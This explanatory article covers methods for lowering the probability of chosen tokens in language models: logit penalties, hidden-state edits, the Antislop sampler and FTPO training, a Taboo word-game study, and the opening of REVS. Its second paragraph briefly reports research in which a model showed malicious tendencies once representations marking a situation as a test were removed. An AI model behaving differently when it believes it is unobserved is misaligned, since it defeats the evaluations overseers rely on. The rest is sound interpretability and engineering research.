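# Lowering the probability of chosen tokens in language models, and the side effects

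## How a model scores its next token, and why lowering one score moves others

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. To write, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. To make chosen tokens (the target tokens) less probable, engineers and researchers can change the scores the model outputs, retrain it, edit a few of its weights, or alter the vectors it computes while it runs. Probabilities must add up to one, so whichever method they use, the probability a target token loses goes to other tokens. A side effect is any change in the output other than the intended drop. The methods differ considerably in how many side effects they cause and in whether these appear in text unrelated to the target.

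People lower the probability of chosen tokens mostly for practical reasons. A model may have memorised somebody's phone number, or long passages of a copyrighted book, and reproduce them in response to some prompts. Model-written prose also relies on stock phrases that readers recognise and dislike. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, by the makers of the text game AI Dungeon, explains how they let players ban words from their own stories. Researchers also suppress words to learn what a model's internal parts do. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they removed internal representations tied to words such as "fake" and "fictional", which had marked a situation as a test, and the model then showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before.

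### From text to scores

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. "Time", "time" and "time" with a space in front can all be different tokens, so suppressing a word usually means suppressing several tokens. OpenAI warns in its help pages that even then the word can reappear as a sequence of smaller tokens, and penalizing one of those also makes other words that contain it less likely.

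Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard picture of this process. Each token position has a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Every layer reads from this sum and adds its result back to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. The value of the stream after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer.

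A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately, and it consists of neurons. A neuron has an input vector $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. It compares the hidden state $x$ with $k_i$, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function $f$ to get an activation $m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$, and adds $m_i v_i$ to the stream. The whole block therefore adds

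$$\sum_i m_i v_i .$$

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, derived how one such term changes the prediction. If we ignore normalisation and write $w_t$ for the output vector of token $t$, adding $m_i v_i$ to the state multiplies the unnormalised probability of token $t$ by $e^{m_i (w_t \cdot v_i)}$. This applies to every token in the vocabulary at once, so each time a neuron is active, it raises the unnormalised probabilities of some tokens and lowers those of others.

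The tokens that one neuron pushes up often belong together. Graduate students examined the 30 top-scoring tokens for each of a sample of neuron output vectors in GPT-2 and judged that about 37% of those tokens fitted a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One vector favoured *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda*, *burgers*, *bar* and *sushi*. Weakening that neuron to make "coffee" less likely will also make "sushi" less likely.

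After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, sets out the step: the model divides the state by its overall scale and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. (Some models also subtract the mean first.) The unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $w_t$ per token, then turns the normalised state $h$ into one score per token, the logit $z_t = w_t \cdot h$. Finally the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

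$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of token $t$'s probability to token $s$'s is $e^{z_t - z_s}$, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, therefore measure a change in the logits by its range, the difference between the largest and smallest change across the vocabulary. A token whose logit stays the same can still gain or lose probability when other logits change.

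### Reading a prediction halfway through

Since all layers add to the same stream, a researcher can treat a hidden state from the middle of the model as if it were the last one. This method, called the logit lens, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the intermediate state, which gives a ranking of tokens for each layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it to find the layer at which a correct answer becomes less likely. In GPT-2, these intermediate distributions approach the final answer more or less steadily, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B. The lens might show C entering the top 20 at layer 6, then rising to first place by the last layer.

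The lens is an obvious tool for finding a target token, because it suggests the layer at which the token becomes likely, but it has two weaknesses. First, the unembedding matrix fits the final state, and middle layers may store information in a different format. The readout from early layers is often gibberish, and the 2023 study found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others until the very last layers. Second, the lens doesn't show what later layers will do. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be outweighed by what later layers add, and *PatchLens* (2026) points to the opposite case, where later layers rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. A target token can therefore disappear from the lens at layer 20 and still be the model's output, so one has to run the remaining layers to find out whether an edit works.

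### The exact cost of a penalty on one logit

The simplest way to suppress a token is to subtract a number $b$ from its logit and leave all other logits as they are. Call this a pure penalty. If the target had probability $p$, its share of the softmax sum shrinks by the factor $e^{-b}$, and the sum itself shrinks by

$$Z = 1 - p + p e^{-b} .$$

The target's new probability is $q = p e^{-b}/Z$. Every other probability grows by the same factor, $1/Z$, so the ratios among them don't change. The target's log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, fall by exactly $b$. *RATIO* (2026) uses this relation in reverse to calculate how far to correct a logit that compression has distorted. With $p = 0.2$ and $b = 5$, the target drops from 20% to about 0.17%, and every other probability grows by about a quarter.

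To put a single number on such a change, researchers mostly use the KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_t P_t \log \frac{P_t}{Q_t} ,$$

measured in nats when the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero when the two are identical. It is not symmetric, and for suppression this matters more than usual.

Take KL(after, before), which averages over what the model puts out once the penalty is in place. For every token except the target the log-ratio is $-\log Z$. For the target it is $-\log Z - b$. Averaging gives

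$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{after}, \text{before}) = -\log Z - bq \;\le\; -\log(1-p) .$$

The bound holds however large $b$ is, and it equals the divergence produced by deleting the token and rescaling the remaining probabilities. In the example, the divergence is about 0.213 nats and the bound is 0.223. A pure penalty therefore changes the distribution very little where the target was already improbable, since the bound is only about 0.001 nats for a probability of one in a thousand. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard decomposition for a whole text, in which the total divergence is the sum of these per-token divergences, averaged over the texts that the altered model writes.

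The other order behaves differently. An identity stated in *DV-Lens* (2026) for arbitrary changes to the logits reduces, for a pure penalty, to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{before}, \text{after}) = pb + \log Z .$$

As $b$ grows, $\log Z$ approaches $\log(1-p)$ while $pb$ keeps increasing. With $p = 0.2$, the divergence is 0.78 nats at $b = 5$, almost 20 at $b = 100$, and infinite under an outright ban. The intended effect itself causes this increase, because this order averages over what the *original* model would have written, and a token's contribution grows without limit as its new probability approaches zero. Xu reports KL(before, after), while Entesari and colleagues report KL(after, before). A divergence reported without its order is of very little use for judging how much an intervention disturbed the model.

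Neither order measures whether the text is still good. The makers of AI Dungeon asked GPT-3 for the capital of France while penalising the tokens for " Paris" and " par", and it answered "France is a country". As the formula predicts, the penalty had moved probability to the next most likely tokens. The cap would have given some warning of this. If the model had given "Paris" a probability of 95% (an invented figure), the cap would have been $-\log 0.05$, or about 3 nats. Penalties do little harm to the text where a model has good alternatives. In OpenAI's example, a sentence about making soup, the model may well write "saucepan" once "pot" has a heavy penalty.

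### Why an edit to the hidden state disturbs other tokens

Suppose someone wants the same result by changing the hidden state just before the unembedding matrix. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the state changes the logit of every token $t$ by $w_t \cdot \delta$. To match a pure penalty, this change would have to equal $-b$ for the target and zero for all other tokens, plus any constant shared by the whole vocabulary.

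The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, about 65 tokens for every dimension, so the token vectors have to overlap. Researchers call the resulting limit the softmax bottleneck. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states that if the logits for any collection of inputs are stacked into a table, the table's rank is no higher than the dimension of the residual stream. Entesari and colleagues conclude that adding vectors to the final state can therefore produce only a restricted family of output distributions, which generally doesn't include the ideal one.

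An invented model with two dimensions, four tokens and no normalisation shows the effect. The hidden state is (2, 1) and the target token is "doctor". The shortest edit that lowers the target's logit by 2 moves the state backwards along the vector for "doctor", from (2, 1) to (0, 1).

| Token | Token vector | Logit before | Probability before | After the state edit | After a pure penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
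| doctor | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 43.7% | 23.9% | 9.5% |
| nurse | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | 53.3% | 43.5% | 85.7% |
| gravel | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | 0.8% | 23.9% | 1.3% |
| of | (0, −1) | −1.0 | 2.2% | 8.8% | 3.5% |

The edit lowers the logit of "doctor" by 2, as planned. It also lowers the logit of "nurse", the main alternative, by 1.6, because the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. "Doctor" therefore falls by only 0.4 relative to "nurse", and its probability ends at 24%, compared with 9.5% under the pure penalty. The logit of "gravel", whose vector points the opposite way, rises by 2. Its probability goes from under 1% to 24%, the same as "doctor", compared with 1.3% under the pure penalty.

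Which intervention changed the distribution less depends on the order of the KL divergence. KL(after, before) is 0.70 nats for the state edit and 0.28 for the pure penalty, while KL(before, after) is 0.32 for the state edit and 0.40 for the penalty. But these figures compare a weak suppression with a strong one, since the state edit lowers "doctor" only to 24% and the penalty lowers it further. A pure penalty of 0.91 would also bring "doctor" to 24%, with a divergence of 0.09 nats in either order. About seven eighths of the state edit's 0.70 nats come from changes in the relative probabilities of the three tokens it was not meant to affect.

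A better edit would not fully solve the problem. If the vocabulary were only "doctor", "gravel" and "of", moving the state by (−1, −1) would lower the score of "doctor" by 1 and raise the other two by 1, which has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering "doctor" alone by 2. No other move does this, and it stops working if "nurse" is added to the vocabulary, because it lowers "nurse" by 1.4 when it should raise it by 1. In general, $d$ dimensions give enough freedom to handle $d + 1$ tokens exactly, and real vocabularies are far larger than that.

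The limit applies to the whole distribution, not to any single token's probability. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a model needs only two dimensions to give the most probable token its correct probability, to any precision, whatever the vocabulary size. A state edit can therefore easily get the target's own probability right, but it fails to keep tens of thousands of other tokens in their old proportions. In a real model with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, most of them may move only a little.

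The example left out normalisation, which adds a further disturbance. Shortening the state along one direction reduces its overall scale, and dividing by that smaller scale enlarges the parts the edit left unchanged. If the toy model divided its state by the root mean square of its coordinates, as many real models do, the unedited second coordinate would rise from 0.63 to 1.41.

The length of an edit also predicts its effect poorly. Xu tested this in ten open models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families by changing the final state along the directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they changed the predicted distribution several times as much. The small differences between leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", lie largely along these directions.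 The effect varied considerably between documents, and in total it was larger than that of random changes in only 47 to 68% of them. Entesari and colleagues derive a cap on KL divergence from the length of an edit, but it is a worst-case cap, because it has to hold even for an edit in the direction that the unembedding matrix amplifies most.

Near-ties of this kind also limit how small a side effect can be reliably measured. Wu and Xu ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on 500 prompts without changing its weights. Processing a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of on its own changed the most probable next token on 1.0% of the prompts, purely because of rounding. Switching between two mathematically equivalent ways of computing attention changed it on 8.0% in low-precision arithmetic. A before-and-after comparison needs the same software and settings for both runs, or it will count rounding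 errors as side effects.

### Output scores, weights and hidden states

An intervention can change the output scores, the weights or the hidden states, and each requires a different kind of access.

Changing the output scores requires the least access to the model. The user adds a number to chosen logits at each step. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* that this requires no weights, gradients or hidden states, so it can work through a company's programming interface. In OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one such interface, the number ranges from −100 to 100, and −100 should effectively ban a token. However, OpenAI notes that support for parameters varies, particularly among newer reasoning models, and Microsoft has listed this one as unsupported for the reasoning models it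 hosts. A fixed penalty also lowers a word's log-odds by the same amount in every context, whether a medical record or a joke, and anyone who runs the model without the penalty gets the original probabilities.

Changing the weights requires access to them. Fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on new examples, also needs suitable text and enough computing power to calculate gradients. Rewriting weights directly needs much less of both but depends on first finding the right ones, for instance those of neurons whose output vectors promote the target. With either method, every copy of the changed model includes the change, which adds no computation at run time. The bottleneck also affects training. Corrections to the logits have to pass backwards through the unembedding matrix to reach the layers below, and Godey and Artzi measured that 95 to 99% of their size is lost on the way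 in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. The remaining correction points only roughly in the intended direction.

Changing the hidden states requires control over the model while it runs, but the weights can stay the same. The operator can add a steering vector, a fixed or computed vector that pushes the output one way, or remove the state's component along a chosen direction (projection). Either method can be switched on for some prompts and off for others. An edit after the last layer passes through only the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix and the softmax, so its effect on the next token can be calculated exactly, as in the example with "doctor" and "gravel". After an edit in the middle of the model, all the remaining layers compute their own contributions from the altered state.

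## Banning words during generation and training them away: the Antislop study

A pure penalty acts on one token, but people who want to suppress words usually have a long list, and many of those words consist of several tokens. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) worked with lists of stock phrases that language models overuse in fiction. They suppressed the phrases in four ways (a fixed penalty on tokens, a sampler that deletes a phrase and tries again, and two kinds of fine-tuning) and measured how each affected the rest of the writing.

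To find which phrases a model overuses, the researchers first had each model write 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit. They then divided the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human writing. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. It used the combination "heart hammered ribs", counted without the small words in between, 1,192 times as often. Nearly all models overuse some of the same words, such as "flickered", which was among the 120 most overused words in 66 of 67 models. But the lists differ enough between model families that each model should have its own ban list. For Gemma, the published settings for a list of 2,000 patterns specify 1,000 single words, 500 pairs and 500 triples.

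### Which piece of a word to ban

A tokenizer may split "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic". To ban the word, the token ban in the study puts a logit bias of −100 on "cat" at every step, which also stops the model from writing any other word that begins with that token. With thousands of patterns on the list, the ban blocks a large number of word beginnings, many of which also start ordinary words.

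A ban can instead block only the last token of an unwanted sequence, and only when that token would complete it. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, describes an option that does this. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the same rule. At each step, its method finds every banned sequence whose earlier tokens are already in the text and sets the probability of its final token to zero.

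This leaves "cat" and "catalogue" available, but the ban takes effect only after "cat" is already in the text, so the model has to finish the word some other way. With a phrase like "voice barely above a whisper", such a ban may block only the last word.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose that at one point in a story the model gives "cat" a probability of 20%, and that "atonic" follows "cat" 90% of the time.

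| Method | "catatonic" | Other words starting with "cat" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| Ban on "cat" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ban on "atonic" after "cat" | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Going back and choosing again without "cat" | 0% | 2% | 98% |

Banning "cat" removes the harmless words that start with it along with "catatonic". Banning "atonic" makes those harmless words ten times as likely as before, because its 90% probability can only go to other continuations of "cat", most of which will fit the story badly. Backtracking avoids both problems, and Paech and colleagues built their sampler on it.

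### The backtracking sampler

The Antislop Sampler works as follows:

1. The model generates text as usual, and the sampler keeps the probabilities from every position.
2. The sampler compares the text so far with the ban list.
3. If it finds a complete banned pattern, it returns to the position where the pattern began and discards everything from there on.
4. It lowers the probability of the token that began the pattern, according to the rule
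$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s} ,$$
where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1.
5. It draws a new token from the adjusted distribution. A filter called min-p first drops every candidate whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely candidate's.
6. If the draw produces the same token again, the sampler lets the pattern stand and ignores it at that position from then on. Otherwise it could loop forever.

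Once the probabilities are rescaled, the rule in step 4 subtracts $10 s \ln 10$, or about $23s$, from the token's logit. A strength of 0.2 subtracts 4.6 and full strength subtracts 23. Unlike an ordinary logit bias, the penalty applies to one token at one position, and only after the model has written the unwanted phrase there. In the example, "cat" is kept whenever something other than "atonic" follows it, so the other words that begin with "cat" keep their 2%. Only the 18% of draws that ended in "catatonic" are resampled.

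The sampler also matches only whole words, so listing "cat" doesn't block "cation". Patterns can also be regular expressions, which can each match many different strings. The team wrote a set of these for sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y", which some models used 6.3 times as often as human writers. With these patterns banned, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, no longer produced any such sentences.

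At strengths below 1 the ban is soft, and a banned word can still appear where nothing else fits. The paper gives the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the ban list. The model writes "The art of Tapestry", giving "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, the sampler lowers "Tapestry" by a factor of 100, to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times the probability of "Mural". The min-p threshold in the example is a tenth of the top candidate's probability, so the filter drops "Mural" and leaves "Tapestry" as the only candidate. By the same arithmetic, "Mural" would pass the filter at strengths above about 0.23, and "Tapestry" would drop out above about 0.43.

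To test the soft ban, the researchers asked for short stories that had to contain a banned phrase exactly three times. A strength of 0.4 worked best. It removed about 90% of the banned patterns from ordinary stories and still let the model use a phrase when the prompt required it. A fixed penalty strong enough to amount to a ban would block the phrase in both cases.

Backtracking slows generation because it discards finished text, and with a long list it can happen hundreds of times in one story. On a single Nvidia H100 processor, generation speed in tokens per second fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few users need 8,000 bans. Part of the slowdown also comes from their implementation, which generates text in chunks and checks it only at the end of each chunk.

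### Training on a single token

Fine-tuning moves this overhead from every use of the model to one round of training. Paech and colleagues use the sampler to produce the training data. Each time the sampler backtracks, they record the text up to that point, the token that began the banned pattern (the rejected token), and the alternatives that passed the min-p filter (the chosen tokens). In the paper's example, the text ends with "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

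The training method is called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) because it trains only the token that comes next in each example. Let $y_j$ be the logit of token $j$ in the model during training and $y_j^{\text{ref}}$ the same logit in the original model. For each chosen token $c$, the gap to the rejected token $r$ is $\Delta_c = y_c - y_r$. Training minimises a sum of three terms.

The preference term pushes every chosen token above the rejected one, until it leads by a margin $m$:

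$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \frac{m - \Delta_c}{m} \text{, limited to between 0 and 1.}$$

With the default margin of 2, a chosen token that trails the rejected one gets a weight of 1. A chosen token that leads by 1 gets a weight of 0.5, and one that leads by 2 or more gets a weight of zero. Once every chosen token leads by at least 2, the preference term switches off for that example, and each alternative is at least $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected token. If there are four alternatives, each leading by exactly 2, the rejected token keeps about 3% of the probability that the five tokens share, so "Elara" becomes rare after "Princess" but remains possible.

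The target term holds the chosen and rejected tokens, together called $T$, near their original logits, with some slack:

$$L_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\ 0\right)^2 .$$

Each of these logits can move by $\tau$ without any cost (0.5 in the settings for Gemma), and beyond that the cost grows with the square of the excess. The non-target term covers the rest of the vocabulary, $N$, and allows no slack:

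$$L_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{j \in N} \left(y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}\right)^2 .$$

The full loss in the Gemma settings is $L_{\text{pref}} + 0.05\, L_{\text{target}} + 0.4\, L_{\text{nontarget}}$, so the method constrains untargeted tokens more strongly than targeted ones.

### Squared error instead of KL

Fine-tuning methods often keep a model close to its original by penalising the KL divergence between the two. Paech and colleagues penalised squared error on the logits instead. When training lowers the probability of a rejected token, other tokens gain that probability. A KL penalty treats this gain as drift from the original model and pushes against it.

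The derivative of KL(before, after) with respect to a token's logit is the token's new probability minus its old one. Suppose a pure penalty on the target raises an unrelated token from 8% to 10% while that token's own logit stays the same. The derivative is then 0.02, so training would push the logit down even though it needed no correction. The squared error for the same token and its derivative are both zero, so the anchor does not counteract a pure penalty on untargeted tokens' logits.

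The squared error has two weaknesses. It penalises adding the same constant to all logits, although this does not change the probabilities. It also gives every token equal weight, however improbable the token is. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so moving one untargeted logit by 1 adds less than two millionths to the total loss, even if that token was the leading candidate. The term therefore protects mainly against a general drift in logits across the vocabulary and does little to protect any single token.

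FTPO also computes the loss only at the positions where a banned pattern began. The rejected token is only the first piece of that pattern, so for "voice barely above a whisper" the training lowers the probability of "voice", which could also make the word less likely in harmless sentences with a similar context. The loss doesn't measure changes to predictions in other text, so the method relies on small updates and early stopping to limit them. For Gemma, the team trained only the last five layers and the unembedding matrix, using added low-rank matrices (a common way to fine-tune with fewer trainable numbers). They stopped when the model preferred the chosen tokens in 85% of cases.

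### The comparison with Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a standard method for fine-tuning a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It can also train on single tokens, and Paech and colleagues gave it the same preference data. DPO uses one chosen token per example. In that case its standard loss reduces to

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(\Delta - \Delta^{\text{ref}})\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} ,$$

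where $\Delta$ is again the gap between the chosen and the rejected logit, and $\Delta^{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap in the original model.

Only two logits appear in this formula, so the loss falls as the gap between them widens, whatever happens to the other tokens. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two logits apart, and only the setting $\beta$ controls how quickly that push weakens. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the main experiment, the push still has about three quarters of its initial strength after the gap has widened by 5. At $\beta = 1$, it has about 1%.

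The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B with ban lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The lexical diversity score combines several measures of how varied the vocabulary is, scaled so that the original model scores 100.

| Model | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
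|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

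FTPO removed more of the banned patterns than DPO at every list length and did less damage on every measure. The difference was largest in stories of about 30,000 tokens, where DPO's score with 8,000 patterns fell to roughly half the original. But FTPO with 2,000 patterns still lost 3.1 percentage points on MMLU, a test unrelated to clichés in fiction. Under both methods, MMLU scores fell least with the longest list, so this side effect doesn't simply grow with the number of banned patterns.

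The sampler and the token ban both leave the model's weights unchanged, but only the token ban damaged the writing. The sampler removed every banned pattern, and its stories scored higher than the original model's. Under the token ban, the model repeated itself, misspelled words and became incoherent, and with 8,000 patterns its writing quality fell to 28 out of 100. One would expect these failures when a model can't begin many of the words it needs.

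The writing scores came from other language models. GPT-5 rated 1,000 stories per condition for spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the long stories. Such models can surely detect text as broken as the token ban's. It is much less certain that human readers would notice a one-point difference between FTPO and the original model, or that they would prefer the stories without the stock phrases. The rubric doesn't cover clichés, and the researchers call for human raters to repeat the test.

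The comparison also puts DPO at a disadvantage, because the early stop at 85% suits FTPO. In a separate run with 1,000 patterns, DPO's writing quality fell sharply once the model preferred the chosen tokens in more than about 40% of cases, whereas FTPO could reach nearly 100% with little damage. With $\beta$ at 1, DPO lost less than 1% of its quality, but it removed only 74.7% of the banned patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO on the same data.

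The study also tested FTPO on two other models. In Mistral Small, it removed 89% of 1,000 patterns, again without a loss of quality. Llama 3.3 70B tended to repeat itself after this kind of training, so the team trained only its unembedding matrix. This removed 66% of the patterns and lowered quality by about one point.

### How far the logits can move

A further experiment changed the settings of FTPO one at a time and recorded how far the logits moved. When training reduced the weight of the target term to zero, the untargeted logits fell by 3.17 on average and the chosen ones by 2.91. Most of this is a shared shift, which the softmax ignores. Subtracting the average change of the untargeted tokens leaves the part of the rejected token's drop that affects its probability:

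| Setting | Change in the rejected logit relative to untargeted tokens | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target term eight times as strong | −1.6 | 55.9% | 69.7 |
| Default | −3.7 | 84.5% | 67.9 |
| No target term | −5.1 | 94.5% | 39.7 |
| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | −6.7 | 98.2% | 19.6 |

The text got worse as the rejected tokens fell further, and in the run at the bottom of the table the model repeated single words. A pure penalty of 6.7 on a few tokens wouldn't do this, so the damage must come from other changes that training made to the weights. These are only four runs, but they suggest that the margin and the target term matter at least as much as the anchor on the rest of the vocabulary, which all four used. A high suppression rate is not harmful in itself, since the default settings removed 92% of the 2,000-pattern list without hurting the writing.

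Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) applies FTPO to a model that repeats one passage until it runs out of space. Paech, the first author of *Antislop*, also wrote this article, so it is not independent evidence. The rejected token is the one that starts the first repetition. In an early version of one Liquid AI model, this was most often " the", in 11% of cases. The same limit applies here, since nobody could ban " the" outright. FTPO lowers its probability only where a loop begins, and the share of answers with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4%.

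Even so, the company had to limit how often the most frequent problem tokens appeared in the training data, because suppressing them too strongly made the model's reasoning worse. It also stopped training much earlier, once the chosen tokens were more probable than the rejected ones in 35% of cases. Longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

Probability taken from one unwanted token can also go to another. Liquid AI found that new tokens began to trigger loops after the first round of training, and that a second round helped. The Antislop pipeline runs at least twice so the second pass can catch stock phrases that appear only after the first set is removed.

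### Masks, backtracking and steering in a word game

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain related words, and the others try to guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play it with 194 Italian cards. The game provides a test that the Antislop study lacks, because a description is only good if someone can guess the word from it.

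The researchers compared four ways of enforcing the rules on Gemma 3 4B. In one, the prompt listed the forbidden words. In another, a static mask blocked all tokens that shared a beginning with a forbidden word or its stem. A third method, backtracking, checked each finished word and, if it was forbidden, went back and blocked the token that had started it. The fourth steered the hidden states using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks hidden states down into many features, each with its own direction. For each forbidden word, the researchers picked the feature that responded most strongly to it at layer 29 of 34. During generation, they pushed the hidden state away from the average of these features' directions.

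Without restrictions, 34.0% of the descriptions followed the rules. The prompt raised this to 91.2%, backtracking to 96.4% and the static mask to 98.5%, but steering raised it to only 55.7%. The test was somewhat unfair to steering, since it used only one feature per word and one layer. Still, the model could clearly produce a concept's words even after steering had lowered that concept.

The static mask blocked far more tokens than necessary. For the exclamation *accipicchia*, one of the forbidden expressions was *per la miseria*, which contains the Italian words for "for" and "the". The mask therefore removed 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles. On average it blocked 469 tokens per card. Even so, the descriptions were hardly worse than those written with backtracking. Gemma ranked the first token of the right answer among its ten most likely for 17.5% of the descriptions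 under the mask and 17.0% under backtracking. The masks were much smaller than the ban lists in the Antislop study, and the descriptions were limited to 30 words, which leaves little room for errors to build up.

Both methods had another side effect, making OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b give away the answer more often. When the model played without first reasoning in writing, it gave away the answer in 12.9% of unrestricted descriptions and in 17.5% with either the mask or backtracking. With reasoning switched on, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.7% under the mask and to 12.4% under backtracking. The rules in these tests didn't block the answer, which is an obvious substitute for the words they did block.

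The most conspicuous side effect was that steered descriptions often slipped from Italian into another language, usually English, French or Spanish. This happened in 44.8% of the steered descriptions that people read, compared with 6.3% of the masked and backtracked ones combined and none of the prompted ones. People guessed the word from 38% of the masked or backtracked descriptions, 31% of the steered ones and 23% of the prompted ones. With only eight participants and 80 cards, these differences are uncertain, but there is no sign that banning tokens makes short descriptions less useful than asking the model in the prompt to avoid them.

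### Thousands of small penalties

Cohen and colleagues pushed down thousands of tokens at once without the collapse seen under token banning, and the model's results improved. They calculated one fixed bias for every token in the vocabulary and added it at each step, regardless of the text. To find the biases, they had Llama 3.1 8B answer training problems many times and recorded which tokens occurred in correct answers. They weighted each occurrence by the inverse of the probability the model had given it, so that common tokens had no automatic advantage. The bias for a token is the logarithm of this weighted average plus a small constant that steadies the estimate for rare tokens. Finally, they shifted all the biases so that their mean was zero.

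With this bias, the model's accuracy on the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. Of the tokens it wrote, 137 had become more likely on average and 5,602 less likely. Among those that fell most were " Question", " Examples" and " Lesson", which tend to appear when the model stops solving a problem and starts imitating a web page with exercises. Thousands of ordinary words and fragments, such as " while" and " because", also fell. Many of them fell because tokens from correct answers became more likely, which left less probability for other tokens, and the method provides no evidence that they do any harm.

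The main difference from a ban is that the penalties were small. For 99% of the suppressed tokens, the average drop in log-probability was less than 1, so they kept more than a third of their probability. The largest average drop was 3.4. The model could still produce " because" in a context where it was very likely, whereas a bias of −100 would have ruled it out.

A fixed bias still suppresses a word where it is useful as well as where it isn't. Cohen and colleagues calculated a second version that rewarded short answers, and it made 4,023 tokens less likely. Llama's solutions became 8% shorter on average, falling from 941 to 864 tokens, while Qwen3-4B's hardly changed. This version also suppressed " Check", which often begins the step where the model verifies its result. When the researchers strengthened the reward for brevity, the model eventually stopped too early and its accuracy fell.

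## Demoting tokens inside neurons: REVS

A neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream only when the text activates it. Editing the neurons that produce a token could therefore suppress it mainly where those neurons are active, whereas a fixed logit bias applies in every context. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2025), short for rank editing in the vocabulary space, used this idea to stop models from reproducing memorised personal data. The method depends on an earlier finding about what neurons add to the stream.

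### Neurons that promote tokens

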